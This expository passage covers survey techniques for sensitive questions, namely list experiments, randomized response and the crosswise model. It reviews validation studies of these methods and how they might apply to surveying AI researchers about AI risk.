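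In a list experiment, half of the respondents see several harmless statements and the other half see the same list plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements are true. If the average is 2.0 for the short list and 2.3 for the long one, researchers estimate that the sensitive statement is true for 30% of respondents. Respondents don't need to use dice or birthdays, but anyone who reports that every statement on the long list is true reveals her answer to the sensitive one.

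List experiments need large samples, because the harmless statements add noise and only half of the sample sees the sensitive one. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error with 300 people is about 10 points, nearly twice the spinner's. At that sample size, a list experiment is more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question's bias exceeds about 10 points. If the bias is 5 points, the list experiment needs about 1,200 people to be more accurate.

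*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) pooled three decades of list experiments and compared them with direct questions. The bias in direct answers was typically smaller than 10 percentage points, and in some areas about zero. If AI experts resemble the people in those studies, a list experiment with a few hundred of them would usually make the estimate worse. However, those studies mostly concerned politics and prejudice, and few respondents had jobs that depended on their answers.

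A list can also reveal a panelist's answer. If the harmless statements are stable facts about her and her count rises from two to three between waves, she has almost certainly moved above 10%. Changing the harmless statements in each wave would prevent this but would add more noise.

### Tests against the truth

The strongest evidence in favor of randomized response comes from studies in which researchers knew the true answer. In *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning*, van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues interviewed people whom investigators had already identified as committing social security fraud, though the interviewers did not know this. Every honest respondent should have admitted fraud. Randomized response produced more admissions than direct questions, but according to *Accounting for self-protective responses in randomized response data* (2008),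 it still found only about half of the offenders.

Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) compared survey answers with the official result of a 2011 referendum on abortion in Mississippi. Direct questions substantially underestimated the votes against the measure. The indirect methods came much closer, and randomized response was among the least biased. This is encouraging for opinion surveys, because a vote is closer to an opinion than to a crime. However, they could check only the totals against the official result, and false answers in opposite directions can cancel out.

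Respondents do not always follow the rules of randomized response. Kellogg Insight's *Surveying Sensitive Topics* describes a survey about benefit fraud in which people rolled two electronic dice. They had to answer "yes" if the total was 2, 3 or 4, "no" if it was 11 or 12, and truthfully otherwise. Böckenholt and van der Heijden found more "no" answers than their model predicted, and truthfulness was related to respondents' education and to how clear the instructions were.

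It's easy to see why an innocent person might disobey. One in six rolls orders her to say yes to something she has not done. Suppose the true rate is 5% and 30% of people who roll a forced yes say no instead. The share of yes answers is then 15.4%, less than the 16.7% that the dice alone should produce, and the estimate is

$$\frac{15.4\%-16.7\%}{0.75}\approx-1.7\%.$$

John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) found such negative estimates in several of the nine experiments in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*. In most of the experiments, randomized response also produced lower estimates than direct questions. Respondents worried that others would interpret an innocent answer as an admission. The problem disappeared when the behavior was socially desirable, or when the researchers described it that way. A small change to the procedure that addressed the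 worry also reduced the problem.

In surveys about AI risk, both high and low estimates can be awkward to give, so this reaction could bias the results in either direction. Warner's spinner may be safer here than forced answers because it never requires anyone to say something false.

Errors in the opposite direction are harder to notice. In an online survey experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 6,505 people played dice games in which they could cheat, and researchers compared what they reported with what they had done. Two versions of randomized response did not reduce misreporting. The crosswise model caught more of the actual cheaters but also made honest people appear to be cheaters, and no method did better than asking directly.

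Most earlier studies could not have detected this, because they treated a higher rate of admissions as a more truthful one. *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Höglinger, Jann and Diekmann, 2016) reported that one version of the crosswise model produced the highest estimates of cheating and plagiarism in a survey of students. Some of the additional students counted as cheaters may have been honest but misunderstood the question, although the higher estimates looked like a success at the time.

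Jerke, Johann and colleagues (2019), in *Too sophisticated even for highly educated survey respondents?*, interviewed academics about indirect questions on research misconduct. Most could follow the instructions, but many did not understand how the methods protected them. In the Dutch team's own pretest, by contrast, the academics considered a video explaining randomized response redundant, but only eight took part.

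Trust is a separate difficulty. In De Schrijver (2012), *Sample Survey on Sensitive Topics*, respondents had little trust in either of the two online versions she tested. AI researchers would probably find the arithmetic easy, but they know that a website with electronic dice can record every roll. If they instead tossed two coins of their own and judged the second statement only if both landed heads, the odds would be the same as with a spinner with $p=0.75$, and the website could not record the tosses.
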